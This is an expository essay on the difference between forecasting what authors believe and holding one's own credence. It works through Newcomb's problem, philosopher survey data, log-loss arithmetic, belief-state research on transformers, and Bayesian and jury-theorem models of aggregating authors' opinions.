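# Predicting what authors believe and having a credence of one's own

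## Newcomb's problem and two attitudes to a divided debate

A forecast of opinion is an estimate of what people believe or will say. A credence is a degree of confidence that something is true. A person can have either without the other. For example, a political reporter may forecast a referendum result to within a percentage point and have no idea which way to vote. The difference now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Where writers disagree, a model that predicts them well must represent who tends to say what, and how often. This leaves open whether the model also has a credence of its own about the disputed claim.

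Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about what it is rational to choose, is a convenient test case. Philosophers have argued over it for more than half a century without settling it. Nobody can look up the answer, but two large surveys have measured how philosophers divide on it.

### The boxes and the two arguments

The American philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969. A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. She knows all of this except the forecast. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays with the same title,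 uses these sums.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing starts from the fact that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take two nearly always leave with $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever way people choose. A person who learns that she is about to one-box should then expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. If she learns that she is about to two-box, she should expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. The predictor need not be very good, since with these sums one-boxing has the higher expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Evidential decision theory generalises this reasoning by ranking each act according to how good an outcome one should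 expect on learning that one will perform it.

Two-boxers point out that the predictor finished work yesterday, so nothing the person does now can change whether the million is in the box. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. A well-meaning friend who could see inside the opaque box would tell her to take both, whatever the friend saw. Let *q* be her probability that the million is already there. Since her choice has no influence on *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Causal decision theory generalises this argument by ranking acts by what they would bring about. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the two arguments as central to what defines the problem, but also considers arguments for each choice that are less closely tied to either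 theory.

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. Spencer reports the two-boxers' answer that, among people who face a full opaque box, those who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than those who take only the opaque one, and the same holds among people who face an empty one. On this view, one-boxers did well because the predictor gave them better opportunities, and they then passed up $1,000. Arif Ahmed, the editor of the collection, replies that this comparison sorts people by the wrong kind of opportunity. Ahmed thinks opportunities should be measured by what a person, while deliberating, regards as depending on her present intention. By that measure, everyone facing a fallible predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are still richer on average. Spencer objects that, by the same measure, one could improve the opportunities of the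 poor just by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich.

Part of the disagreement is about whether "rational" applies to single choices, as most contributors to the collection hold, or to standing dispositions to choose, as a minority hold. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) illustrates the difference by asking which theory a policy-maker should promote to make a whole population better off. The answer depends on how much a person's decision theory influences the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast falls when everyone follows evidential instead of causal decision theory. On Sjölander's assumptions, which include a predictor accurate enough for evidential theory to recommend one-boxing, causal theory does better if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes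 that ratio is 0.001, so evidential theory does better if Δ is more than a tenth of a percentage point. A committed two-boxer can accept this calculation and still say that someone standing in front of the boxes, with the forecast already made, ought to take both.

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students, who split almost evenly. Each side was sure of its answer, "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in Spencer).

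### Confidence in a claim and belief about a probability

"One-boxing is rational" is a normative proposition, a claim about what a person in that situation ought to do. "Most philosophers who take a side take two boxes" is a sociological proposition, a claim about what people think or write. A person can be more or less confident of either, and philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence. They measure it from 0, certainty that the claim is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, equates credence with confidence in the everyday sense, so that having a credence of 0.5 in rain is being 50% confident that it will rain. Credences guide action, so someone with that credence will think an even-money bet on rain fair and may take an umbrella. Many philosophers also hold that credences should obey the laws of probability,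 which would make it a mistake to be 75% confident of both a claim and its negation.

Many philosophers resist the view that being 50% confident of something is just believing that its probability is 50%. Lennertz illustrates why with an example from Jason Konek. Amy is waiting for a package, and she knows that it has arrived if and only if the prime number 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that a prime that large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she has not worked out which, so her confidence that the package has arrived is, reasonably, 0.5. Yet she does not believe that her evidence makes its arrival 50% probable. Her evidence already fixes the last digit, so she is sure that the probability on her evidence is either 0 or 1, though she cannot tell which. (The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, so this prime ends in 1 and the package has arrived.)

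Lennertz does not take this to refute the view that credences are thoughts about probability. On Lennertz's account, Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50% for the purpose of deciding what to do, much as an engineer accepts Newton's laws without believing them strictly true. That dispute can stay open here, since both sides agree that the probability in question would be the degree to which evidence supports the claim, not a relative frequency, which is the proportion of cases in which something happens. People are unlikely to confuse the two in the case of Amy's package, because there is no obvious frequency. In Newcomb's problem there is one, the fraction of philosophers who favour one box. A view's opinion share is the fraction of a stated group who hold it. The opinion share for one-boxing is easily mistaken for a credence in one-boxing, because both are numbers between 0 and 1 attached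 to the same sentence.

Amy's position also has a close counterpart among philosophers. A philosopher may think that the arguments about Newcomb's problem, properly followed through, settle it completely, but not know whether they support one-boxing or two-boxing. Her credence in one-boxing might then be 0.5. If she learned that philosophers favour two-boxing by three to two, she would know the exact share of opinion on each side, but her own confidence might or might not change.

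### What a language model predicts

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers show it passages from books, websites, papers and forums. At each point they compare its probabilities with the token the author wrote. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model that has had only this training is called a pretrained model.

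A model's probabilities for single tokens determine its probability for a whole continuation, which is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible continuations of a text. Suppose an essay has just described the boxes and now begins "I would therefore take". To use invented figures, a model might give 0.5 to continuations in which the author takes both boxes, 0.3 to those in which the author takes one, and the remaining 0.2 to all others. These probabilities depend on the context. If the essay carries the name of David Lewis, a leading defender of causal decision theory, a good model's probability for both boxes should rise sharply. If nothing indicates who the author is, the penalty favours probabilities that match how often such authors choose each option.

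Fine-tuning is any further training after pretraining. Developers may show the pretrained model examples of questions with good answers, or let it produce answers and reward the ones that people or automatic graders rate highly. Most people who use a chatbot are using a fine-tuned model. It still assigns probabilities to the next token, but its probability for "both boxes" now reflects partly how authors write and partly which answers earned reward.

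Researchers now use such models to forecast opinion, and they extract the forecasts in more than one way. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested sixteen models on polling questions, including 250 that nine pollsters in nine countries asked in October and early November 2026, after every model had finished training. Most of the models stated in words what percentage of the public would choose each option. The three smallest had trouble giving sensible percentages, so the researchers prompted them to answer as a single respondent and took the forecast from the next-token probabilities. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had GPT models impersonate, one by one, the physicists and philosophers of science who had taken an earlier survey. The models rated thirty philosophical statements about physics from 0 to 100 as each of those people might. One statement was that our most successful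 physics shows what the world is really like. If a model playing a particle physicist rates it 80, the accuracy of that rating depends on what the physicist would answer, not on whether the statement is true.

### The two attitudes in philosophers

People can hold a forecast and a credence at once, and one survey collected something close to both. In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments for their views on thirty questions, and 931 completed the survey. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports that on Newcomb's problem, 31.4% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 21.3% accepted or leaned toward one, and 47.4% gave some other answer. That last group includes the 23.5% of all respondents who said they were not familiar enough with the problem and the 13.3% who were agnostic or undecided. The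 21.3% for one box consists of 11.7% who accepted it and 9.6% who leaned toward it. "Accept" and "lean toward" are coarse measures, but they record a respondent's own view of which choice is rational.

At the same time, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey" that asked people to forecast the results. For each question, forecasters estimated what percentage of the target faculty would take each side and what percentage would give any other answer. The forecasters included 216 members of the target faculty, who badly underestimated how many colleagues would decline to pick a side. Bourget and Chalmers therefore dropped the other answers and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. On that basis, the actual share for two boxes was 59.6% and the average forecast was 60.0%.

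Individual forecasts were much less accurate than that near-perfect average. Forecasters missed the true figure for Newcomb's problem by 15.7 points on average, but their overestimates and underestimates happened to cancel out. A forecaster who was 15.7 points too low would have predicted about 44% and been wrong about which side had the majority. The errors did not cancel out on whether aesthetic value is subjective, where the average forecast was 67.7% and the actual share was 45.7%. The group's average came within 1.2 points of the true figure on only five questions, including Newcomb's problem.

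Across the survey as a whole, Bourget and Chalmers found that forecasters tended slightly to underestimate how many colleagues agreed with them. On average, they put the popularity of their own views 2.5 points too low and that of opposing views 1.4 points too high. If they had simply inferred their colleagues' views from their own, they should have erred in the other direction. These averages cover all thirty questions and hide wide variation, so they don't show how one-boxers in particular forecast Newcomb's problem, and some individuals may well have projected their own opinions onto everyone else.

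A faculty member could consistently accept one-boxing and forecast that 60% of her colleagues who took a side would favour two boxes. Bourget and Chalmers could check her forecast by counting answers, and it was very nearly right. Counting could not show whether she was right to accept one-boxing, because that depends on whether one-boxing is the rational choice. She would have had to revise her forecast if a thousand more questionnaires had arrived, but finding a flaw in the argument for two-boxing that no one else had noticed could have made her surer of one-boxing without changing her forecast for 2009. A colleague among the 13.3% who were agnostic or undecided could have made the same forecast with the same confidence.

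If we again leave out the other answers, 70.4% of the decision theorists in the 2009 survey favoured two boxes, compared with 59.1% of everyone else. Only 31 respondents listed decision theory as a speciality, so a few people could have changed the 70.4% figure considerably.

A second survey followed in 2020, with 1,785 respondents from a much wider range of departments. Among the 1,071 who knew the problem well enough and did not skip it, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, the official tally. About 30% gave other answers. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, warn against comparing these figures with the 2009 ones to infer a trend, because the 2020 population was broader, respondents could more easily endorse several answers, and the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue,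 whereas the 2009 percentages include them. That last difference alone raises the 2020 figures for both one box and two.

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the breakdown for decision theorists in 2020. Of the 48 who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. The post's author reports these figures and then calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", a clear example of reporting an opinion share while holding a firm credence against the majority. One can ask whether the author should have given the specialists more weight. Bourget and Chalmers, in their paper on the 2009 survey, declined to claim that philosophers' opinions are evidence for philosophical conclusions. Even someone who gives those opinions a great deal of weight has to infer a conclusion from the count.

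### The predictor as a forecaster

Newcomb's problem itself includes a forecaster, the predictor who fills the boxes. Philosophers usually say little about how this predictor works, but Sjölander lists what one might use: a person's age, sex and education, and perhaps also eye movements, body language or brain activity. In Sjölander's model, the prediction depends on the facts about the person that the predictor consults, the decision theory the person follows, and chance. The model has no term for the predictor's own opinion about which choice is rational, and the problem does not need one. A predictor who favours one-boxing, one who favours two-boxing and a machine with no opinions would fill the boxes identically if they made the same forecasts.

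The predictor may still have to know a lot about the debate. If the best clue to someone's choice is that she follows causal decision theory, the predictor has to know that the theory recommends taking both boxes, and perhaps which objections tend to make its followers doubt it. This is knowledge of what the theory implies and how people respond to it, and it doesn't settle whether the theory is true. A human predictor might also imagine herself in front of the boxes and note which choice she leans toward. Her own view would then enter the forecast, but only as a sample of one, and she should discard it if most people turned out to choose differently.

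If the 2009 faculty who took a side each faced the boxes and acted on their view, a perfect predictor would leave the opaque box empty for about three in five of them and put a million dollars in it for the rest. These predictions would all be correct, whichever group was choosing irrationally.

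## What a forecast of authors' opinions is about

Like Newcomb's predictor, a language model can forecast well without knowing which choice is rational. The model can do this because its pretraining penalty doesn't depend on whether an author is right.

### The forecast with the lowest penalty

Take a large set of essays on Newcomb's problem that read alike up to the point where the author takes a side. A fraction *s* of them go on to defend two-boxing, and the rest defend one-boxing. A model that cannot tell the essays apart must give them all the same forecast, a probability *p* of two-boxing. Its penalty is −ln *p* on each essay that defends two boxes and −ln(1 − *p*) on each essay that defends one. The average over the whole set is the expected log loss:

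*L*(*p*) = −*s* ln *p* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*s*/*p* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only where *p* = *s*. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so the model's loss is lowest at that point, when its probability for two-boxing equals the share of essays that defend it.

If 60% of the essays defend two-boxing, a forecast of 0.60 has an average log loss of about 0.67 nats per essay (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). A forecast of 0.99 averages about 1.85. Its loss is half a nat lower on each essay that defends two-boxing, but it loses 4.6 nats on each essay that defends one-boxing, and those make up 40% of the set. These losses are the same whether two-boxing is rational, irrational, or neither because the question has no answer.

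The same numbers score quite differently as credences. Suppose someone knew which view was true and gave each thinker a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of her credence in that view.

| Number given to two-boxing | Average cost as a forecast of the essays | Cost as a credence, if two-boxing is rational | Cost as a credence, if one-boxing is rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
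| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A probability of 0.99 is a bad forecast of the opinions in these essays whichever answer to Newcomb's problem is correct, but as a credence it is either excellent or terrible, depending on that answer. Developers could not train a model on the last two columns because they would first need an agreed answer to the problem.

The fraction *s* is a share of texts, not of people. Ten papers by one one-boxer have ten times as much weight in training as a single paper by a two-boxer, and an undecided philosopher may never write about the problem. Even an ideal pretrained model would therefore forecast what people publish, which may differ from how they would answer a questionnaire.

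### A sum over possible authors

Real essays usually contain clues to who wrote them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as the stage in which language models learn to simulate diverse characters. On that picture, a model's forecast of the view an essay will defend is a weighted average over the people who might be writing it:

P(view | prompt) = Σ P(view | author) × P(author | prompt)

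The first factor is the probability that a given author defends the view. The second is the probability, given the text so far, that this author is writing. The formula simplifies by assuming that the prompt affects whether the view is defended only through what it reveals about the author. *Stories in Space* (2026) uses a slightly more general version for language models, in which hidden "concepts" replace authors and the output may also depend directly on the prompt.

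Two-boxing had 39.03/70.22, or about 0.56, of the answers that took a side in the 2020 survey, according to PhilPapers' totals. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* puts its share among decision theorists at 73/94, or about 0.78. (Both shares are approximate, because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Suppose a model has learned these shares and is given an essay signed "a philosopher". It should forecast two-boxing with a probability of 0.56. If someone changes the byline to "a decision theorist", the forecast should rise to 0.78. Each author is as likely to two-box as before, and only the weights given to the authors have changed. The new byline adds no argument to the essay and doesn't make causal decision theory more plausible.

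A byline can also lower the forecast. In the narrower group of departments that resemble those of the 2009 survey, 41% of specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy chose one box and 29% chose two. A byline naming that field should bring the forecast of two-boxing down to about 0.41, the two-box share among those who chose a side, though only 17 of these specialists answered. Less explicit clues also change the forecast. Decision theorists were about 6% of the philosophers who took a side in 2020, and excluding them leaves a two-box share of about 0.54. If an unsigned essay's notation makes it 50% likely that a decision theorist wrote it, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.54, or 0.66.

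A new argument in the prompt would normally change the forecast too, but its effect would depend on what people who write such arguments, or have just read them, tend to say next. A weak argument for one-boxing is excellent evidence that its author is a one-boxer, so it might move the forecast as much as a strong one.

Researchers already use prompts in this way. The impersonations in *Can Machines Philosophize?* used prompts that gave each person's academic profile or philosophical beliefs. For philosophers, the prompts included each one's preferred positions in the debate over scientific realism, which is about whether successful theories describe the world as it is. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) similarly reconstructs election votes from sociodemographic profiles. It treats a language model as a mapping from context, including demographic signals, to plausible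 beliefs and choices.

### Uncertainty about a population

A model may also be unsure how a population divides. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti clarifies what this uncertainty is about. If we ask philosophers about Newcomb's problem one at a time, in random order, a forecaster who thinks the order is irrelevant will give "two-box, two-box, one-box" the same probability as "one-box, two-box, two-box". A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. De Finetti proved that if this holds for sequences of every length, the forecaster's probabilities match those of someone who believes the population has a fixed share of two-boxers, is unsure what that share is, and treats each answer as an independent draw from that population.

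*Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the probability of the next item is therefore an average over the possible sources of the sequence, with each source weighted by its probability given the items so far. This average has the same form as the sum over authors, with possible populations in place of authors.

For example, a forecaster might begin by treating every share of two-boxers from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If six of the first ten philosophers choose two boxes, her forecast for the eleventh is 7/12, or about 0.58, but she is still very unsure of the share, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If 600 of the first 1,000 choose two boxes, her forecast is 0.60 and her standard deviation is about 0.015, so she knows quite precisely how the population divides. According to the theorem as stated in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), her uncertainty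 was about the long-run frequencies of the answers.

The 60% of philosophers who favor two-boxing may have seen that it is rational, or they may be mistaken because one-boxing is rational. Any given sequence of answers is equally probable under both hypotheses, so a forecaster who starts out evenly divided between them will still be evenly divided after a million questionnaires. To learn from the answers which hypothesis is true, she would have to assume something about how often philosophers get such questions right.

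De Finetti's theorem does not apply directly to ordinary text, because word order matters. It applies to a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only if the transformer's own predictions are exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* makes this condition explicit, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes ways to encourage models to meet it. Some features of a document, such as its mixture of topics, depend much less on word order, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models represent these features. They trained a small transformer on 10,000 artificial documents, each containing 100 words drawn from a mixture of five topics. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, then identified a document's main topic between 70.5% and 82.8% of the time, depending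 on how evenly the documents mixed their topics. A statistical model built for this task was correct between 79.6% and 87% of the time.

### Tracking the source of a text

The formulas so far describe what an ideal predictor would do. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began a line of research that provides evidence that transformers do something similar. They studied text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading in the middle does not know which step comes next. If she sees a 1, it might be the fixed 1 or a random one. If she sees 11, she knows that the second 1 was random and that a 0 must follow. Her probabilities for the hidden state at each point are her "belief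 state", which she updates by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. For this process, the belief states of an ideal observer form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer reproduced the fractal. The pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, so the fractal was not an artifact of fitting the map. In a second process, many different belief states lead to the same forecast for the next symbol but to different forecasts further ahead. The network's internal states retained the information needed only for those later forecasts. Distances between them closely matched the distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched those between next-symbol forecasts (0.31).

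These systems had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Later work has extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer builds up the pattern through attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers split their representation of a source into parts.

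In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open language models trained on ordinary data. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the ideal belief states from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. When the researchers edited the activity to match a different belief state, the models' forecasts moved towards the ones that state implied. Editing in a random belief state had no such effect. However, the processes were fairly predictable, and the smallest model did worse on some of them. The edits may also have worked only by changing the part of the representation that encodes the next-symbol forecast.

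*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" as a technical term for any summary of the text so far that is as good as the text itself for predicting what follows. For an essay on Newcomb's problem, such a summary would have to include whether the author is likely a one-boxer or a two-boxer and how far the argument has got. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the different users in a model's training data as separate components of the source, so that the model has to infer from the context which user is writing and what state that user is in. A model could be highly confident, in this sense, that a two-boxer is writing, but its summary would need to include whether the two-boxer is right only if that helps to predict the rest of the essay.

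### Data and truth as standards

Even if these internal states represent something, they may not be beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that in a purely pretrained model they are not. Their argument depends on what would make such a state defective. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but it need not be for other representations. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective even if it gives me useful confidence in the kitchen, whereas imagining the same thing is not defective just because it is false.

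Pretraining, they continue, adjusts a model's states so that its probabilities match the text in the training data. A state therefore works properly if it contributes to the right probabilities and is defective if it contributes to the wrong ones. This standard refers directly only to the data, not to the world the data describe. Since no state has truth as its own standard, they conclude, none is a belief.

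Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model might learn the data by building an accurate picture of the world, and that accuracy would probably help. But if a simpler, inaccurate picture predicted the text better, a model that used it would be working as it should. They limit their conclusion to models whose only training is pretraining on ordinary text. They think fine-tuning for truthfulness, connection to the world through perception, or training on text chosen for its truth might make a model's states aim at truth, as beliefs do. For models that have beliefs, they propose a way to calculate credences from the probabilities of affirmative answers.

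The most disputable step is the inference from what training optimises to what each state is for. Natural selection optimises reproduction, yet the heart is for pumping blood, because hearts contributed to reproduction by pumping. Human beliefs presumably also exist because of selection for reproduction, but most philosophers would not conclude that truth is irrelevant to whether they are correct. Similarly, if training preserved a state because representing some fact accurately lowered the penalty, then representing that fact accurately might be the state's function. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that accuracy was still only a means, but the objection has some force wherever a model predicts text well because it is right about the world.

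### Paris and the two boxes

Shai and colleagues quote a stronger version of this thought from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". This is plausible for the capital of France. The fact that it is Paris helps to predict news reports, railway timetables, quiz answers and novels about ministers. People who write about the capital mostly learned which city it is, directly or indirectly, from the facts. Their mistakes vary, with one person writing Lyon and another Marseille. A model can predict all this text most simply by representing where the capital is and allowing for occasional errors.

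Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters by training transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would split its probability equally between the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, a modest preference for truth. When all the errors on a given type of problem followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models with up to about three billion parameters also stayed close to 50% when the false rule was consistent.

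The model's preference then depended on frequency. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it accounted for 80%, the model preferred it in 90%. The general pattern has exceptions. Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for truth on the main set of problems even when the errors were random, and models did show some preference for the correct solutions over one consistent false rule of a different design. Krestnikov has not established which features of a false rule explain this difference. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the problems were not philosophical.

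Still, Newcomb's problem looks much more like the case of the consistent rule. Evidential and causal decision theory each give systematic answers across a family of problems, and their defenders apply them carefully. If one camp is wrong, its members are wrong in the same way, for reasons a model can learn and reproduce. Once a model has learned both theories and how their defenders argue, information about which theory is correct would hardly improve its predictions.

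A text predictor can also track truth by learning which authors are reliable. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models group authors with shared features into "personas" and use these to tell true statements from false ones. A writer who gets dates, chemistry and geography right probably gets the capital of France right too. This helps very little with Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers publish in the same journals, and an author's record on capitals or probability theory is little evidence of which side has the better argument.

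Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found a similar difference between settled and disputed claims inside fine-tuned models. They trained three kinds of probe to distinguish true from false statements, using uncontroversial claims based on Wikipedia and a model with no character assigned. They then instructed the model to respond as an American liberal or an American conservative. On other uncontroversial claims, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate with no character, and accuracy stayed high with both characters, although one probe fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative. On disputed claims, the probes' readings depended on the character. For factual claims that liberals typically endorse, the median probability that one probe assigned to a claim being true was 86% with no character and 98% with the liberal. With the conservative, the median was well below 50% on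 all three probes.

These disputes were political, and some of them have well-documented answers. Many claims popular with conservatives registered as untrue even when the model was playing a conservative, so the character did not fully determine the readings. The probes may also be picking up more than the model's view of the facts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that such readings often shift with surrounding text that should not affect whether a statement is true. Still, the results fit the expectation that a model can use one representation of Paris for nearly every author, but does better to vary its representation of a disputed claim with the speaker.

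Knowing the answer to Newcomb's problem could still help a predictor of text in one way. If one side's argument is sound, and philosophers tend eventually to accept sound arguments, then knowing which side is right would help to forecast what they will write in a century. It would help much less with predicting the essays available for training, which come from more than fifty years in which neither side has persuaded the other.

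## From the share of authors to a credence

What people write about Newcomb's problem might be evidence about its answer, even if knowing the answer would barely help to predict what they write. A patient who learns that most cardiologists would recommend surgery in her case becomes more confident that surgery is best, even if she can't follow their reasons. Similarly, a thinker who learns that 60% of authors defend two-boxing might become more confident that two-boxing is rational.

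Besides counting recommendations, the patient assumes that cardiologists recommend surgery more often when it is best than when it isn't, and that they didn't all copy one colleague. The thinker needs similar assumptions about how reliable authors are on Newcomb's problem and how independently they reach their views. Her credence depends far more on these assumptions than on the 60%.

### One hundred authors

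Suppose exactly one of the two choices is rational and the thinker starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. She then learns that 60 of 100 authors defend two-boxing and 40 defend one-boxing. By Bayes' theorem, her new odds that two-boxing is rational are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this split if two-boxing is rational divided by its probability if one-boxing is rational.

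Let *r* be each author's reliability, the probability that an author defends whichever choice is in fact rational. Suppose also that, given which choice that is, the authors' answers are independent of one another. If two-boxing is rational, 60 authors are right and 40 are wrong, which has a probability proportional to *r*⁶⁰(1 − *r*)⁴⁰. If one-boxing is rational, 40 are right and 60 are wrong, and the corresponding figure is *r*⁴⁰(1 − *r*)⁶⁰. Her old odds were even, so her new odds are just the ratio of the two:

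*r*⁶⁰(1 − *r*)⁴⁰ / *r*⁴⁰(1 − *r*)⁶⁰ = (*r* / (1 − *r*))²⁰

| Reliability of each author | Odds on two-boxing | Credence in two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 to 55 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

A thinker who adopted the opinion share as her credence would in effect be assuming a reliability of about 0.505, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose that figure. We should expect a reliability below 0.50 on a question with a tempting wrong answer. Many one-boxers and two-boxers think Newcomb's problem is such a question, but they disagree about which answer is the tempting one.

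The exponent in the formula is the margin between the camps, 60 minus 40, so she could not work out her credence from the share alone, even if she knew the reliability. At a reliability of 0.55, a 60% majority among ten authors gives a credence of 0.60, while the same majority among a hundred gives 0.98. In the 2009 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, roughly 292 respondents favoured two boxes and 198 favoured one. With that margin of 94, a reliability of 0.55 would put the odds on two-boxing at more than a hundred million to one. Even a reliability of 0.51 would give a credence of about 0.98. Few people, including two-boxers, would accept that an online survey could justify so much confidence. If they are right, philosophers must be barely better than chance on this question, or their answers must be far from independent.

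Using a single figure for reliability also assumes that authors are equally good at recognising either answer. Suppose instead that the way universities teach decision theory inclines people towards two-boxing, so that 65% of authors would defend it if it were rational and 55% would defend it even if it were not. Each author who defends two-boxing is still some evidence for it. But a split of 60 to 40 is about midway between what the two hypotheses predict, so the thinker's credence in two-boxing is 0.49. If the split were 57 to 43, her credence would fall to 0.22, although a clear majority would still defend two-boxing. She has to know how large a majority to expect under each hypothesis before she can use a majority as evidence.

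### What the authors have in common

The best-known theorem about independent judges is the Marquis de Condorcet's, from 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains it, if voters are independent and all have the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its probability of being right approaches 1. At a reliability of 0.55, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time. (The figure of 0.98 above is higher because it takes account of the margin, which Condorcet's theorem ignores.)

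Votes can fail to be independent even if nobody copies anybody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters' judgments often have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, which usually make people right or wrong together. Philosophers who write about Newcomb's problem start from the same story about the boxes, and most have encountered the same few arguments, often in the same papers and seminars. They also read and answer one another, so an influential essay can lead to a dozen others that agree with it.

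Statisticians sometimes express such dependence as a reduction in the number of sources. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modeled sources with correlated errors and found that a set of them carries as much information as some smaller number of independent sources. In the simplest case, where every source is equally precise and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, *n* sources are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.19, a hundred sources are equivalent to about five independent ones, and adding more sources can never raise that number above 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

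That formula is for numerical estimates, so it applies only loosely to authors who pick a side. But suppose the hundred authors provide as much information as five independent ones who split in the same proportion, three to two. The margin is now 1. At a reliability of 0.55, the odds on two-boxing are 11 to 9, so the thinker's credence is 0.55, the same as if she had consulted a single author who was a two-boxer.

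Another way to model dependence is through its source, such as shared evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider jurors who see the same body of evidence, which may be misleading, but never directly observe whether the defendant is guilty. They prove that, as the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but doesn't make the evidence any less likely to be misleading.

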